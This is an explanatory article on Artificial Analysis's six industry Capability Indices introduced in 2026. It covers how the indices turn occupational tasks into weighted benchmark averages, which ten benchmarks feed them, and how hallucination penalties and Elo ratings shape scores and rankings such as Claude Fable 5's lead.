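# Artificial Analysis's industry Capability Indices and Claude Fable 5's lead in them

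## What are the Capability Indices, and who publishes them?

The Capability Indices are scores from 0 to 100 that rate AI models on the work of particular professions. Artificial Analysis, a San Francisco company that tests AI models and publishes the results, introduced six of them in July 2026: Finance & Accounting, Legal, Healthcare & Medical, Strategy & Ops, Engineering, and Economics. It already published two others, one for coding and one for agentic tasks, in which a model plans, uses tools and takes many steps. Claude Fable 5, developed by the American company Anthropic, came first in all eight.

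The announcement was a post on X on 7 July, according to *Claude Fable 5比DeepSeek V4 Pro高12分，每任务成本超100倍* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The Decoder published *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* a day later. That article covers price as much as rank, reporting that on one index Claude Fable 5 cost over 100 times as much per task as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 12 points lower.

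Artificial Analysis computes every score by running a model through several tests and averaging the results, weighting each capability according to how often work in the field requires it. The company uses O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks, to identify what that work involves.

### Benchmarks, tokens and effort settings

A benchmark tests different models on the same set of tasks and marks their answers by the same rule. At the start of 2026, for instance, the benchmark CritPt consisted of 71 unpublished physics problems at PhD level. The best model at the time solved 11.6 percent of them, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On MMLU-Pro, an older test of general knowledge, a leading model already scored 90.1 percent. Researchers call such a test saturated because the best models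 get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer show which is better. Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro from its general index in January 2026.

A composite index averages several benchmarks into one number, which makes models easy to compare but hides how they got their scores. In the same round of tests, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54 percent of a set of specialist questions correctly, against 43 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. But when Gemini did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88 percent of the time instead of declining to answer, compared with 58 percent for Opus. A lawyer who has to check every citation may well prefer Opus because it gives fewer wrong answers, even though it also gives fewer right ones. Whoever sets the weights in a composite index decides how much each of these counts, so its ranking may not match the lawyer's preference.

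Models read and write text in tokens, which are often pieces of words, and developers charge by the million tokens, with a higher price for output than for input. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Both prices are four times the median. During Artificial Analysis' general index, the model wrote 275 million tokens, which comes to $11,000 at the listed price, and read 28.3 billion. This hundredfold difference is typical of agentic work, because an agent usually rereads the whole record of its work at each step. Developers discount this repeated input.

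The word in brackets after a model's name is its effort setting, which is how much reasoning the user tells the model to do before it answers. The usual labels at the upper end are high, xhigh and max. More reasoning uses more tokens and costs more, and it often gives a better result. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) asked DeepSeek V4 Flash for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, then raised the setting to high and got "something much better". Artificial Analysis ranks each setting as a separate entry, so one model can fill several places in a table. Late in 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 held the first three places on the Economics Index, at max, xhigh and high.

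Anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weights model. (These are unrelated to the weights in an index.) A hospital or law firm can run such a model on its own machines and keep its records on site, and hosting companies can compete to serve it cheaply. Customers can use a proprietary model only through its developer or the developer's partners.

### The developers and their models

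Most of the July results concern five developers.

- Anthropic makes the Claude family, which in July included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 with a fallback, meaning that Opus 4.8 took over requests that Fable 5 would not answer.
- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had GPT-5.5 in the launch tables and released GPT-5.6, in versions named Sol, Terra and Luna, within days.
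- Google competed with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.
- Z.ai, a Chinese company also called Zhipu AI, released the open-weights model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, by the records of the research group Epoch AI.
- DeepSeek, also Chinese, makes V4 Pro and V4 Flash, which cost a few cents per task on the new indices.

In the eight days from 8 July, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6. According to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), six labs had a model above 50 on the general index, up from two in early June.

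### Artificial Analysis and its ties to the labs

Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron, both former strategy consultants, founded Artificial Analysis. Hill-Smith, who worked at McKinsey, is chief executive, and Cameron is chief product officer. The company has a second office in Melbourne. It says it has tested more than 500 models and more than 100 inference providers, the businesses that run models for paying customers, and that its purpose is to help people "choose which AI technology is best for their use case".

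Artificial Analysis makes its rankings public and earns money from related products and services. It sells businesses quarterly market reports, AI deployment guides, workshops, strategic advice, access to its performance and cost data, and custom benchmarks. A newer product, Optima, which appears on Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, lets customers build their own benchmark. On the page that advertises its reports and workshops, the company also invites "model labs looking for private benchmarking and launch support" to get in touch.

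Artificial Analysis has worked with at least one lab before a launch. On 1 September 2026 it posted that it had "supported" Anthropic with pre-release evaluation of Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to the July winner. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026) reproduces the post, in which the company also announced that the new model topped its general index. Early access helps buyers because the tester can publish results on the day they start asking about the model. It also lets the lab see its score while it can still decide how to present the model.

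The investors have close ties to the industry too. They include Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who founded DeepLearning.AI, and the DeepLearning.AI article on the general index discloses his stake. Artificial Analysis also names Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; Daniel Gross; Adam D'Angelo, who has sat on OpenAI's board; Clem Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weights models; and Guillermo Rauch, the founder of the software company Vercel. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a cyber defense index in September, its partners were Vercel, IBM, NVIDIA and the startup Collinear AI. One of the index's three benchmarks, DeepsecBench, is Vercel's, and IBM and NVIDIA both release their own models.

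Artificial Analysis calls itself "independent" throughout, but it is therefore independent only in a narrow sense. It runs the component tests itself instead of using the figures that labs report, which removes one obvious source of inflated scores, but it has financial ties to the companies it ranks. This doesn't show that those ties have ever affected a score, and the July result has at least some outside support. The Decoder pointed out that Claude Fable 5 was also first in the text, code and agent rankings on 7 July at Arena, a platform where users compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them.

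### Why one general score was not enough

Artificial Analysis already published the Intelligence Index, which combines a broad mix of tests into one score. Three weeks before the industry launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced or reweighted several of these tests to put more emphasis on agentic tasks. In the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 27 October, knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the score, so half of it comes from software and research science. This is a problem for buyers in a single industry, because the score also reflects skills they don't need. An accounting firm, for example, has little use for software or research science, and a model could gain several points by getting better at physics without getting better at accounting.

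According to the methodology that Artificial Analysis publishes, only one of the six industry indices, the Engineering Index, includes the benchmarks behind the coding and science quarters. The others replace them with questions from the industry's own field. Four of the six also give a separate mark for not making things up.

The industry indices made very little difference at the top of the table in July. On 8 July, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 led the general index and took every first and second place on the industry indices (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A buyer who wanted the best model at any price could have relied on the general score alone. Lower down, the order changed considerably from field to field. For example, GLM-5.2 was the best open-weights model on five of the six industry indices, but DeepSeek V4 Pro was the best on Strategy & Ops. The case for the new indices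 is strongest for customers choosing among the cheaper models.

Artificial Analysis warns that the indices "may not apply directly to every use case", and says on each index's page that individual benchmark results may be more informative to a buyer than the composite.

### What the six indices cover

Each index has a page with its scope and a handful of example workflows. Artificial Analysis' *Legal Index* covers knowledge of contract, tort and constitutional law, along with research and drafting, litigation support and compliance review. In one example, the model has to determine whether a non-compete clause, a promise not to work for a rival after leaving a job, is enforceable under a state's precedents. It has to gather the cases, apply each holding to the employee's facts, distinguish the unfavorable rulings and write a report.

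The company lists medicine, public health and the biomedical sciences under the *Healthcare & Medical Index*, along with diagnosis, long patient records and claims files, documentation, and medication management. In one example, the model uses a child's measurements and the prescriber's notes to calculate the amount per dose, converts it into milliliters of the available suspension, and writes instructions for the caregiver that keep the daily total within the safe range.

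The *Finance & Accounting Index* covers accounting, investments and corporate finance, and its tasks include reporting, audit and market research. In one workflow, a company facing an audit under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on corporate accounts, has twelve months of undocumented expense reimbursements. The model must reconstruct them from the ledger, tie each line to evidence and flag any line that has no evidence.

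The *Strategy & Ops Index* covers more general office work: planning, customer support, records management, and related business knowledge. One of its examples is a product recall that raises support requests by 40 percent and leaves customers on hold for 20 minutes. The model sorts tickets by urgency, calms customers in live chat, and follows the approved recall script word for word.

The *Engineering Index* covers civil, electrical and mechanical engineering, including design, analysis, automation and technical documents. In one sample task, the model sizes the components of a wind turbine's support structure to withstand fatigue and extreme wind, and justifies the safety margins under a standard such as IEC 61400.

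The *Economics Index* covers forecasting, modeling and research synthesis in microeconomics, macroeconomics and public finance. In a typical task, the model is given two studies that reach opposite conclusions on the same minimum-wage question. It reads both in full, compares how each tries to separate cause from coincidence, and recommends the more defensible interpretation.

The fields overlap. The finance examples include a warehouse whose picking errors have doubled and a software rollout that three departments are blocking, while the Strategy & Ops page includes a stalled month-end close, which most people would call accounting. A finance department should probably look at both indices. The descriptions have also changed since the launch. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indices* described the Legal Index in terms of knowledge, document analysis, long-context reasoning and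 non-hallucination. On 14 September, the company announced version 1.1 of the whole set, according to Artificial Analysis' *Articles*. By November, Artificial Analysis' *Indexes* had added multi-step office work and the use of software tools to the Legal Index's description.

Artificial Analysis gives example workflows to illustrate work that uses the capabilities each index weights most heavily. It doesn't score models on those workflows, so a model can lead the Legal Index without being asked about a non-compete clause. The scores come from ten separate benchmarks, five of which are used in several of the six indices.

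## How are job tasks turned into a score for each industry?

Artificial Analysis turns O*NET's task lists into a weighted average by naming the capabilities the tasks require, choosing a benchmark for each one and setting its weight. It publishes all three, so anyone can follow the final calculation. But outsiders can't check whether the weights follow from the tasks, because the company doesn't publish the task lists or the rule for turning them into weights.

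### From tasks to weights

The first step is to decide which occupations belong to the field. A legal index could cover only lawyers, or it could also include paralegals, court clerks and compliance officers, which would probably mean more filing and less argument among the tasks. Artificial Analysis hasn't published which occupations it includes. It is also vague about where its list of tasks comes from. The index pages name O*NET, but in its methodology Artificial Analysis refers to "an O*NET-style taxonomy of work activities", which could mean O*NET itself or a similar list of the company's own.

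Artificial Analysis next identifies the capabilities that the tasks require. The Decoder gave financial modeling, contract analysis and clinical decision support as examples, but the finished indices use much broader capabilities, such as "reasoning" and "agentic knowledge work". Most tasks need several of them. The non-compete example requires legal knowledge, reasoning, report writing and care not to invent precedents. Artificial Analysis could count that task once under each capability, divide it among them, or assign it to the most important one. Each rule would give different weights, and the company hasn't published which one it uses.

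"How often" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the number of tasks that need a capability or the time people spend on those tasks. A lawyer may write a hundred routine emails for every appeal brief, so drafting emails would count for little by number of tasks but a lot by time spent.

All 32 weights across the six indices are multiples of five. Raw counts would be very unlikely to produce that pattern, so Artificial Analysis must have rounded the weights or adjusted them by hand.

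The capabilities with no weight are harder to explain. The Strategy & Ops Index has no reasoning component, although one workflow on Artificial Analysis' *Strategy & Ops Index* page requires the model to assess a software company's competitive position and propose three strategic options. The Engineering Index has no component for long documents, although one of Artificial Analysis' examples involves reconciling conflicts across a package of technical drawings. Perhaps these capabilities had small weights that rounded down to zero, or the company considers them covered by agentic knowledge work.

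Awuah-Gyasi and Estrada, of the University of New Mexico, set out a more explicit rule for this kind of matching. They compared over 19,000 occupational tasks with 338 AI capabilities, using language models to turn each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measuring how close the lists were. Their goal was to estimate which jobs AI can affect, not to rank models, and the similarity between two descriptions is a rough guide to whether a model can do a job.

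### The current weights

Artificial Analysis picks one benchmark for each capability, or two in parts of the Engineering Index. In AA-Omniscience, a model answers factual questions from memory. In AA-Briefcase, it completes office projects that end in a spreadsheet, memo or presentation. HLE-Diamond is a set of very hard expert questions. In AutomationBench-AA, the model does routine tasks in simulated business apps. It answers questions about long documents in GDP.pdf and about medical records in MLCR-AA. The last four benchmarks in the table cover science and coding.

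These are the weights in Artificial Analysis' methodology as of early December 2026, in percent:

| Capability | Benchmark | Finance & Accounting | Strategy & Ops | Legal | Healthcare & Medical | Engineering | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field knowledge | AA-Omniscience (accuracy) | 25 | 25 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| Non-hallucination | AA-Omniscience | 15 | 5 | 15 | 10 | – | – |
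| Agentic knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 30 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 15 | 30 |
| Reasoning | HLE-Diamond | 15 | – | 15 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| Agentic tool use | AutomationBench-AA | 10 | 35 | 5 | 15 | – | – |
| Long documents | GDP.pdf | 5 | 5 | 10 | – | – | 15 |
| Long patient records | MLCR-AA | – | – | – | 15 | – | – |
| Science | CritPt, Terminal-Bench-Science | – | – | – | – | 20 | – |
| Agentic coding | Terminal-Bench, FrontierCode | – | – | – | – | 15 | – |

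Even roughly chosen weights are an improvement on the plain average that Artificial Analysis was using in June 2026 for its humanities index, which was separate from the six industry indices. That index averaged four benchmarks, one of which, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanities Index*, simulated technical support for a telecom company. This benchmark therefore made up a quarter of a model's score in history, literature and philosophy.

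### Working out a score

An index score is the sum of its sub-scores, each on a scale from 0 to 100 and multiplied by its weight. The table below shows this calculation for two models on the Legal Index, using invented sub-scores. Model A scores lower than Model B on legal knowledge but much higher on acknowledging when it lacks an answer.

| Capability | Weight | Model A (invented) | Model B (invented) |
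|---|---|---|---|
| Legal knowledge | 30% | 50 | 60 |
| Agentic knowledge work | 25% | 60 | 60 |
| Reasoning | 15% | 40 | 40 |
| Non-hallucination | 15% | 80 | 50 |
| Long documents | 10% | 30 | 30 |
| Agentic tool use | 5% | 50 | 50 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **53.5** | **52.0** |

Model A's total is 15 + 15 + 6 + 12 + 3 + 2.5 = 53.5, which puts it 1.5 points ahead.

If five points of weight move from non-hallucination to legal knowledge, so that knowledge counts for 35% and non-hallucination for 10%, Model A drops to 52.0, Model B rises to 52.5, and the order reverses. The change is realistic, because Artificial Analysis used those two weights in an earlier version of the Legal Index.

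Most changes of this size have a smaller effect. Moving five points of weight from one capability to another changes a model's total by 5% of the difference between its two sub-scores. If the five points came from agentic knowledge work instead, Model A would lose half a point and Model B's score would stay the same. Changing the weights has little effect on a model whose sub-scores are all similar, but a model with uneven sub-scores can gain or lose a couple of points.

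A couple of points can matter at the top of the table, though. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 (max) first on the Legal Index with 63 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (high) second with 62. Rounding to the nearest five can change a weight by up to 2.5 points, and an error that large would shift the gap between the two invented models by a full point. The effect on the gap between Claude and Gemini depends on how different their sub-scores are, but it would be unwise to read much into a one-point lead.

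Before averaging the components, Artificial Analysis converts AA-Briefcase results to the same scale as the others. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which comes from head-to-head comparisons and has no natural maximum. For the general index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The industry indices presumably use the same conversion, since their methodology refers readers to the document that describes it. Claude Fable 5.2 (max) has a rating of 1781 on *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, which converts to about 64 points out of 100. The leader, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max), has 1811, or almost 66 points. In an index where AA-Briefcase counts for 30%, that 30-point Elo lead adds less than half a point.

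This conversion is also one reason outsiders can't always reproduce a total exactly. Artificial Analysis freezes the rating used in the general index when it adds a model, but the rating on the leaderboard can keep changing. Sebastian Raschka, who compares AI models on his website, found that his own averages could differ from the official totals for this reason, with rounding adding small differences. For the Engineering Index, Artificial Analysis also gives one combined weight for two science benchmarks and another for two coding benchmarks, without saying how it splits each weight between the two.

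### How much of each index is about its own field?

The ten benchmarks in the industry indices are the nine that make up the general Intelligence Index plus MLCR-AA. Artificial Analysis' *Finance & Accounting Index* describes "Intelligence benchmarks sliced for finance and accounting tasks", which is closer to how the current version works than The Decoder's July report that the set of tests was assembled fresh for each industry. How specific an index is to its field therefore depends on which benchmarks the company slices by subject, and how finely.

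AA-Omniscience has questions in six domains. Artificial Analysis uses the law questions for the Legal Index and the health questions for the Healthcare & Medical Index, but it uses the same business questions for Finance & Accounting, Strategy & Ops and Economics. The methodology describes this one accuracy score in three ways: as recall of accounting, corporate finance, economics and investments for Finance; as knowledge of business processes and operations for Strategy & Ops; and as recall of "micro and macroeconomics, public finance, and markets" for Economics. Artificial Analysis's Economics page labels the score "Economics Knowledge" but lists the benchmark beside it as "Business Accuracy". AA-Omniscience has 42 topics, so a narrower set of questions might be possible, but the score would then rest on fewer questions. Engineering has a similar problem because its knowledge score covers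 all of science, engineering and mathematics.

The company also splits AutomationBench-AA, whose 657 tasks each belong to only one of six business domains: finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support. The Finance Index uses the finance tasks, and the Strategy & Ops Index uses the other five groups. There are no legal or medical tasks, so the Legal Index and the Healthcare & Medical Index both use the support and operations tasks.

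The choice of slice can make a big difference to a score. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the benchmark in July, the share of objectives that models completed was about half as large on finance tasks as on support and operations tasks. A model that scores 60 on support and operations might therefore score 30 on finance. Its Finance Index total would then be three points lower than if the finance slice were as easy as the one in the Legal Index. For this reason, a model's scores on different indices aren't comparable. Claude Fable 5.2 (max) scores 73 on Engineering and 63 on Legal, but this doesn't mean it is better at engineering than at legal work.

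The indices use AA-Briefcase, HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf in full. AA-Briefcase has four projects, in data science, product management, banking operations and heavy-industry strategy. The methodology describes its role in the Healthcare Index as running "EHR/pharmacy workflows end-to-end" (EHR means electronic health record), and its role in the Legal Index as managing legal matters and drafting documents. But the AA-Briefcase score in both indices comes from the same four business projects.

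HLE-Diamond, which replaced a larger version of the test in Artificial Analysis's general index in October, is officially split by type of question, with 500 testing reasoning and 500 testing knowledge. The index pages list the whole benchmark under "Reasoning", so half of that component seems to come from knowledge questions. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks across ten professional domains, and an average of ten tasks per domain is very few for a separate score. Artificial Analysis publishes a secondary measure by domain, but not the headline measure, which is the share of attempts that meet every criterion.

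Adding up the weights gives the following shares, in percent. The last column counts scores that none of the other five indices uses.

| Index | From AA-Briefcase, HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf | From sliced or specialist tests | Not used in any other index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance & Accounting | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Strategy & Ops | 35 | 65 | at most 35 |
| Legal | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Healthcare & Medical | 35 | 65 | 50 |
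| Engineering | 35 | 65 | 65 |
| Economics | 70 | 30 | 0 |

The figure for Strategy & Ops is a maximum because some of its tool-use tasks also count in the Legal and Healthcare indices. Much of the 65% that makes Engineering look the most specialized covers science and software in general. For example, only nine of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science come from the engineering sciences.

The Economics Index reweights results that already appear elsewhere and has no set of questions chosen specifically for economics. The three unsliced benchmarks make up 70% of it, and the other 30% is the business-knowledge score that Finance and Strategy & Ops also use.

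### Why the indices tend to rank models alike

Indices that share components will tend to give similar results. One way to measure the overlap between two indices is to add up the smaller of the two weights for each score they share. Finance & Accounting and Economics share 75% of their weight, with 30 points from AA-Briefcase, 25 from business knowledge, 15 from HLE-Diamond and 5 from GDP.pdf. Finance and Strategy & Ops share 65%, and Strategy & Ops and Economics share 60%. Legal shares 50% with Economics and 40% with Healthcare. The least similar pair is Engineering and Strategy & Ops, which share only the 15% from AA-Briefcase.

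A 75% overlap leaves little room for the two rankings to differ. If two models are never more than 20 points apart on any component, the gap between them can change by at most 10 points from the Finance Index to the Economics Index, and only if every difference in the weights favors the same model. In practice, some of those differences would cancel out. A model that leads Finance by a clear margin will usually lead Economics too, so a buyer who knows the first result learns very little from the second.

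The shared benchmarks also tend to favor generally strong models. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that ratings on AA-Briefcase rose with scores on the Intelligence Index. However, the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3 did better on AA-Briefcase than their general scores would suggest, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did worse. Because AA-Briefcase is in all six indices, a weakness on it now lowers a model's score in every industry, including those whose work the benchmark doesn't contain.

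Field knowledge varies more. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) scored models by subtracting wrong answers from right ones in *AA-Omniscience*, the company's own paper on that benchmark. Models from three labs led across the six domains. Claude 4.1 Opus was best in law, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A smaller model, Grok 4 Fast, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues concluded that people who need factual knowledge should choose a model by its performance in their field rather than overall. In line with this advice, each industry index includes a knowledge score for its own field, which is then averaged with benchmarks that are the same for every industry.

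The indices may agree partly because professional jobs have a lot in common, and not only because of how the company built them. In one of the Legal Index's own example workflows, a firm tracks 40 lawsuits in three incompatible systems, and the model has to combine them into a single docket and find the conflicting deadlines. This task is more about handling messy records than about law, and the business projects in AA-Briefcase, with their thousands of emails, chat messages and spreadsheets, are a reasonable test of that skill. If such skills make up a large part of every profession, accurate indices would also rank models in much the same order. The July results give this explanation some support, because Claude Fable 5 led both Engineering and Strategy & Ops. Unless those two indices had far more in common then than they do now, shared benchmarks can't fully explain why the same model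 led both.

Artificial Analysis acknowledges that the indices have limits. A chart on each index page breaks the score down by capability, so a law firm can compare models on the law questions alone.

It is unclear whether general office skill carries over to a particular profession, and Artificial Analysis's own choices suggest different answers. Its Healthcare Index tests long-document reading with medical records instead of GDP.pdf, presumably because the company thinks that reading patient files is a distinct skill. It hasn't done the same for law, although it has a suitable benchmark in Harvey LAB-AA, which consists of 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice and whose results it reports separately. If Harvey LAB-AA replaced AA-Briefcase in the Legal Index, specifically legal tests would make up 70% of the score instead of 45%. But the agentic part of the index would no longer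 match that of the other five, and Artificial Analysis would have to run another test on every model before giving it a legal score.

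## What do the tests inside the indices measure?

The ten benchmarks in the industry indices range from factual questions with short answers to office projects that can take a model hundreds of steps. Artificial Analysis wrote two of them and runs its own versions of the other eight, sometimes with different scoring or a different grader from the original. The details below are as of late 2026 and come mostly from *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's technical account of how it runs each test.

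| Benchmark | Maker | Tasks | Attempts per task | Grader | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Artificial Analysis | 3,000 | 1 | One AI model | Private |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Artificial Analysis | 91 | 1 | Panels of AI models | Private |
| AutomationBench-AA | Zapier | 657 | 1 | Program | Private |
| HLE-Diamond | Center for AI Safety, Scale AI | 1,000 | 1 | One AI model | Public |
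| GDP.pdf | Surge AI | 100 | 5 | One AI model | Public |
| MLCR-AA | Wisedocs | 60 | 3 | Panel of AI models | Private |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Stanford researchers, Laude Institute, volunteers | 66 | 3 | Program | Public |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Cognition | 132 | 3 | Program and one AI model | Private |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | CritPt research team | 40 | 5 | Program | Private |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Stanford researchers, Terminal-Bench team | 70 | 3 | Program | Public |

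"Program" means that ordinary code checks the result.

### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience covers six domains: business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. The tested model sees only the question, has no tools, and answers in its own words. GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, compares the answer with the official one and marks it correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

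The industry indices use two scores from these marks:

- Accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions
- Non-hallucination = 1 − (incorrect answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly)

The fraction in the second formula is the hallucination rate, which is calculated only over the questions that a model did not get right. Jackson and colleagues reported an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5 at high effort. GPT-5 therefore gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61% of questions, or about 49% of all questions. Grok 4 had the same accuracy but a hallucination rate of 64%, so it gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions.

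Suppose a model is asked 100 law questions, answers 50 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines the other 30. Its accuracy is 50%. It gave wrong answers to 20 of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, so its hallucination rate is 40% and its non-hallucination score is 60%. The Legal Index weights accuracy at 30% and non-hallucination at 15%, so the two scores contribute 15 + 9 = 24 points.

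If the same model instead guesses on the 30 questions it declined and gets 10 right, its accuracy rises to 60%. But every question it fails is now a wrong answer, so non-hallucination falls to zero and the contribution drops from 24 points to 18. Guessing would break even on the Legal Index only if all 30 guesses were right.

The other indices penalize guessing to different degrees. With the same starting figures, the model would need 24 correct guesses out of 30 to break even on Healthcare & Medical but only 12 on Strategy & Ops. On Finance & Accounting, even 30 would not be enough. Engineering and Economics don't count non-hallucination, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Buyers who want an economics model that declines to answer rather than guess will have to look up its hallucination rate separately.

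Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score for AA-Omniscience, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, but the indices don't use it.

In October 2026 the company cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It dropped questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. If the 3,000 questions are spread evenly, each domain has about 500. For a model that gets half of them right, chance in which questions were included could move accuracy by about 4 points in either direction, or 1.3 points on the Legal Index. All models answer the same questions, so they share some of this error, and the gap between two models is probably less uncertain.

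### AA-Briefcase

Each of the four AA-Briefcase projects simulates several weeks of office work, with two to five tasks a week. Each task requires finished files, such as a financial model, a board presentation or a design mock-up. Experts from companies including Google, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group developed the tasks over several months.

According to Artificial Analysis, the projects contain nearly 2,000 source files, including exports with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. A single task can involve hundreds of files. Some files contradict each other, and some requirements appear in the files but not in the instructions.

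For each task, the model receives an overview of the project and the week, the instructions, and the exact names of the files it must submit. It works in an isolated computing environment without internet access, where it can run code and, if it accepts images, look at pictures of its own pages. It has up to 500 turns and can't ask questions. It can abandon a task that it judges impossible.

The tasks follow one another, but the model does each one in a separate run and doesn't carry over its earlier work. Later tasks may come with a set of earlier results that is the same for every model. This prevents a mistake in the first week from lowering the whole project's score, but it also means AA-Briefcase doesn't test whether a model can recover from its own mistakes over several weeks.

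Artificial Analysis grades each submission in three ways:

- **Rubric:** an AI model applies a list of yes-or-no checks, such as whether the submission uses the right evidence and reaches the right conclusion.
- **Analytical quality:** an AI model compares two models' submissions for the same task and picks the one with the deeper, better-supported analysis, or calls a tie.
- **Presentation:** an AI model makes the same kind of comparison for how professional the files look.

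The combination is meant to catch polished work that is wrong. At the launch in June 2026, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, passed every rubric check on only 3% of tasks, and on 31 of the 91 tasks no model passed more than half of the checks. Models did worse when the evidence was spread across files. The stronger ones passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the prompt, but about 40% of those that needed five or more files.

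Weaker models often missed relevant files or submitted nothing usable, while stronger models more often completed the work but overlooked some requirements. Claude Fable 5 looked at images of its output or other files about 21 times per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so about once in ten tasks and often submitted files it had never viewed. Artificial Analysis thinks this repeated checking helps explain the Claude models' lead in presentation, which is plausible, but the data show only a correlation.

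### From Elo ratings to index points

Comparing two submissions shows which is better but not how good either one is. To turn many such results into a single number per model, Artificial Analysis uses an Elo rating, a method that comes from chess. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

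Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a model with a 100-point lead has about a 64% chance. Adding 500 points to every rating would not change these predictions, so the scale needs a fixed reference point. Artificial Analysis sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000 and fits the other ratings relative to it.

Rubric results don't come from comparisons between models, so the company creates artificial matches by comparing two models' results. It then combines these matches with the ratings for analysis and presentation. If the higher rubric score wins each match, a model that passes one more check than its rival gains as much as one that passes ten more.

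The company also corrects for judges that pick the wrong winner, using a method called Crowd-BT that estimates how reliable the judges are. Suppose model A's submission is better than model B's 80% of the time, and the judge picks the right winner in 90% of comparisons. A will then win 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the recorded matches. An ordinary Elo calculation would put A about 182 points ahead, but correcting for the judge's errors increases the lead to 241 points. The correction widens the gaps between models and, according to Artificial Analysis, leaves their order mostly unchanged.

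The conversion described in the previous section subtracts 500 from a model's Elo score and divides by 2,000, so every 20 Elo points become one point out of 100. The table compares these converted scores with a model's expected win rate against the reference model.

| Elo rating | Converted score | Expected wins against GPT-5.5 (medium) |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 25 | 50% |
| 1400 | 45 | 91% |
| 1800 | 65 | 99% |

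A converted score of 65 means that a model almost always beats GPT-5.5 (medium), not that it completed 65% of the work. The straight-line conversion makes it easier to distinguish strong models, which would all score between 90% and 100% on win rate alone and be nearly impossible to tell apart.

But Artificial Analysis chose the numbers 500 and 2,000, and they affect how much AA-Briefcase counts. Dividing by 1,500 instead of 2,000 would make every gap between models on this test a third larger. That would change the final gaps as much as raising the test's weight by a third and leaving the other weights the same.

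On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in late 2026, first and fifteenth place were 158 Elo points apart. That gap is worth 2.4 points on an index that gives AA-Briefcase a weight of 30%. The published margin of error for most of these ratings is about 10 Elo points either way, or less than 0.2 points on such an index. But each model attempts each task only once, so a second run could produce better or worse files.

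### AutomationBench-AA

The office tasks in AutomationBench-AA come from Zapier, whose software connects business apps, and follow patterns from real use of that software. The model works with simulated versions of products such as Gmail, Google Sheets, Slack, Salesforce and Zendesk. It has 50 turns to finish.

A single task in *AutomationBench* can involve a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a chat app (Shepard and Salimans, 2026). The model has to find out for itself which commands each app accepts. It must also follow written company policies and ignore irrelevant or misleading records. In the public version, the model has only three tools: one to search for the apps' commands, one to run them, and one to encode data (*AssetForge*, 2026).

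A program grades the result by checking the final contents of the apps. Artificial Analysis divides the checks into objectives, which the model must make true, and guardrails, which are true at the start and must stay true. The task's score is the share of objectives completed, but it falls to zero if the model breaks any guardrail.

A hypothetical task has five objectives and one guardrail against emailing customers who have opted out. A model that completes four objectives and follows the guardrail scores 80%. A model that completes all five but emails one of those customers scores zero. A model that does nothing also scores zero, because it completes no objectives.

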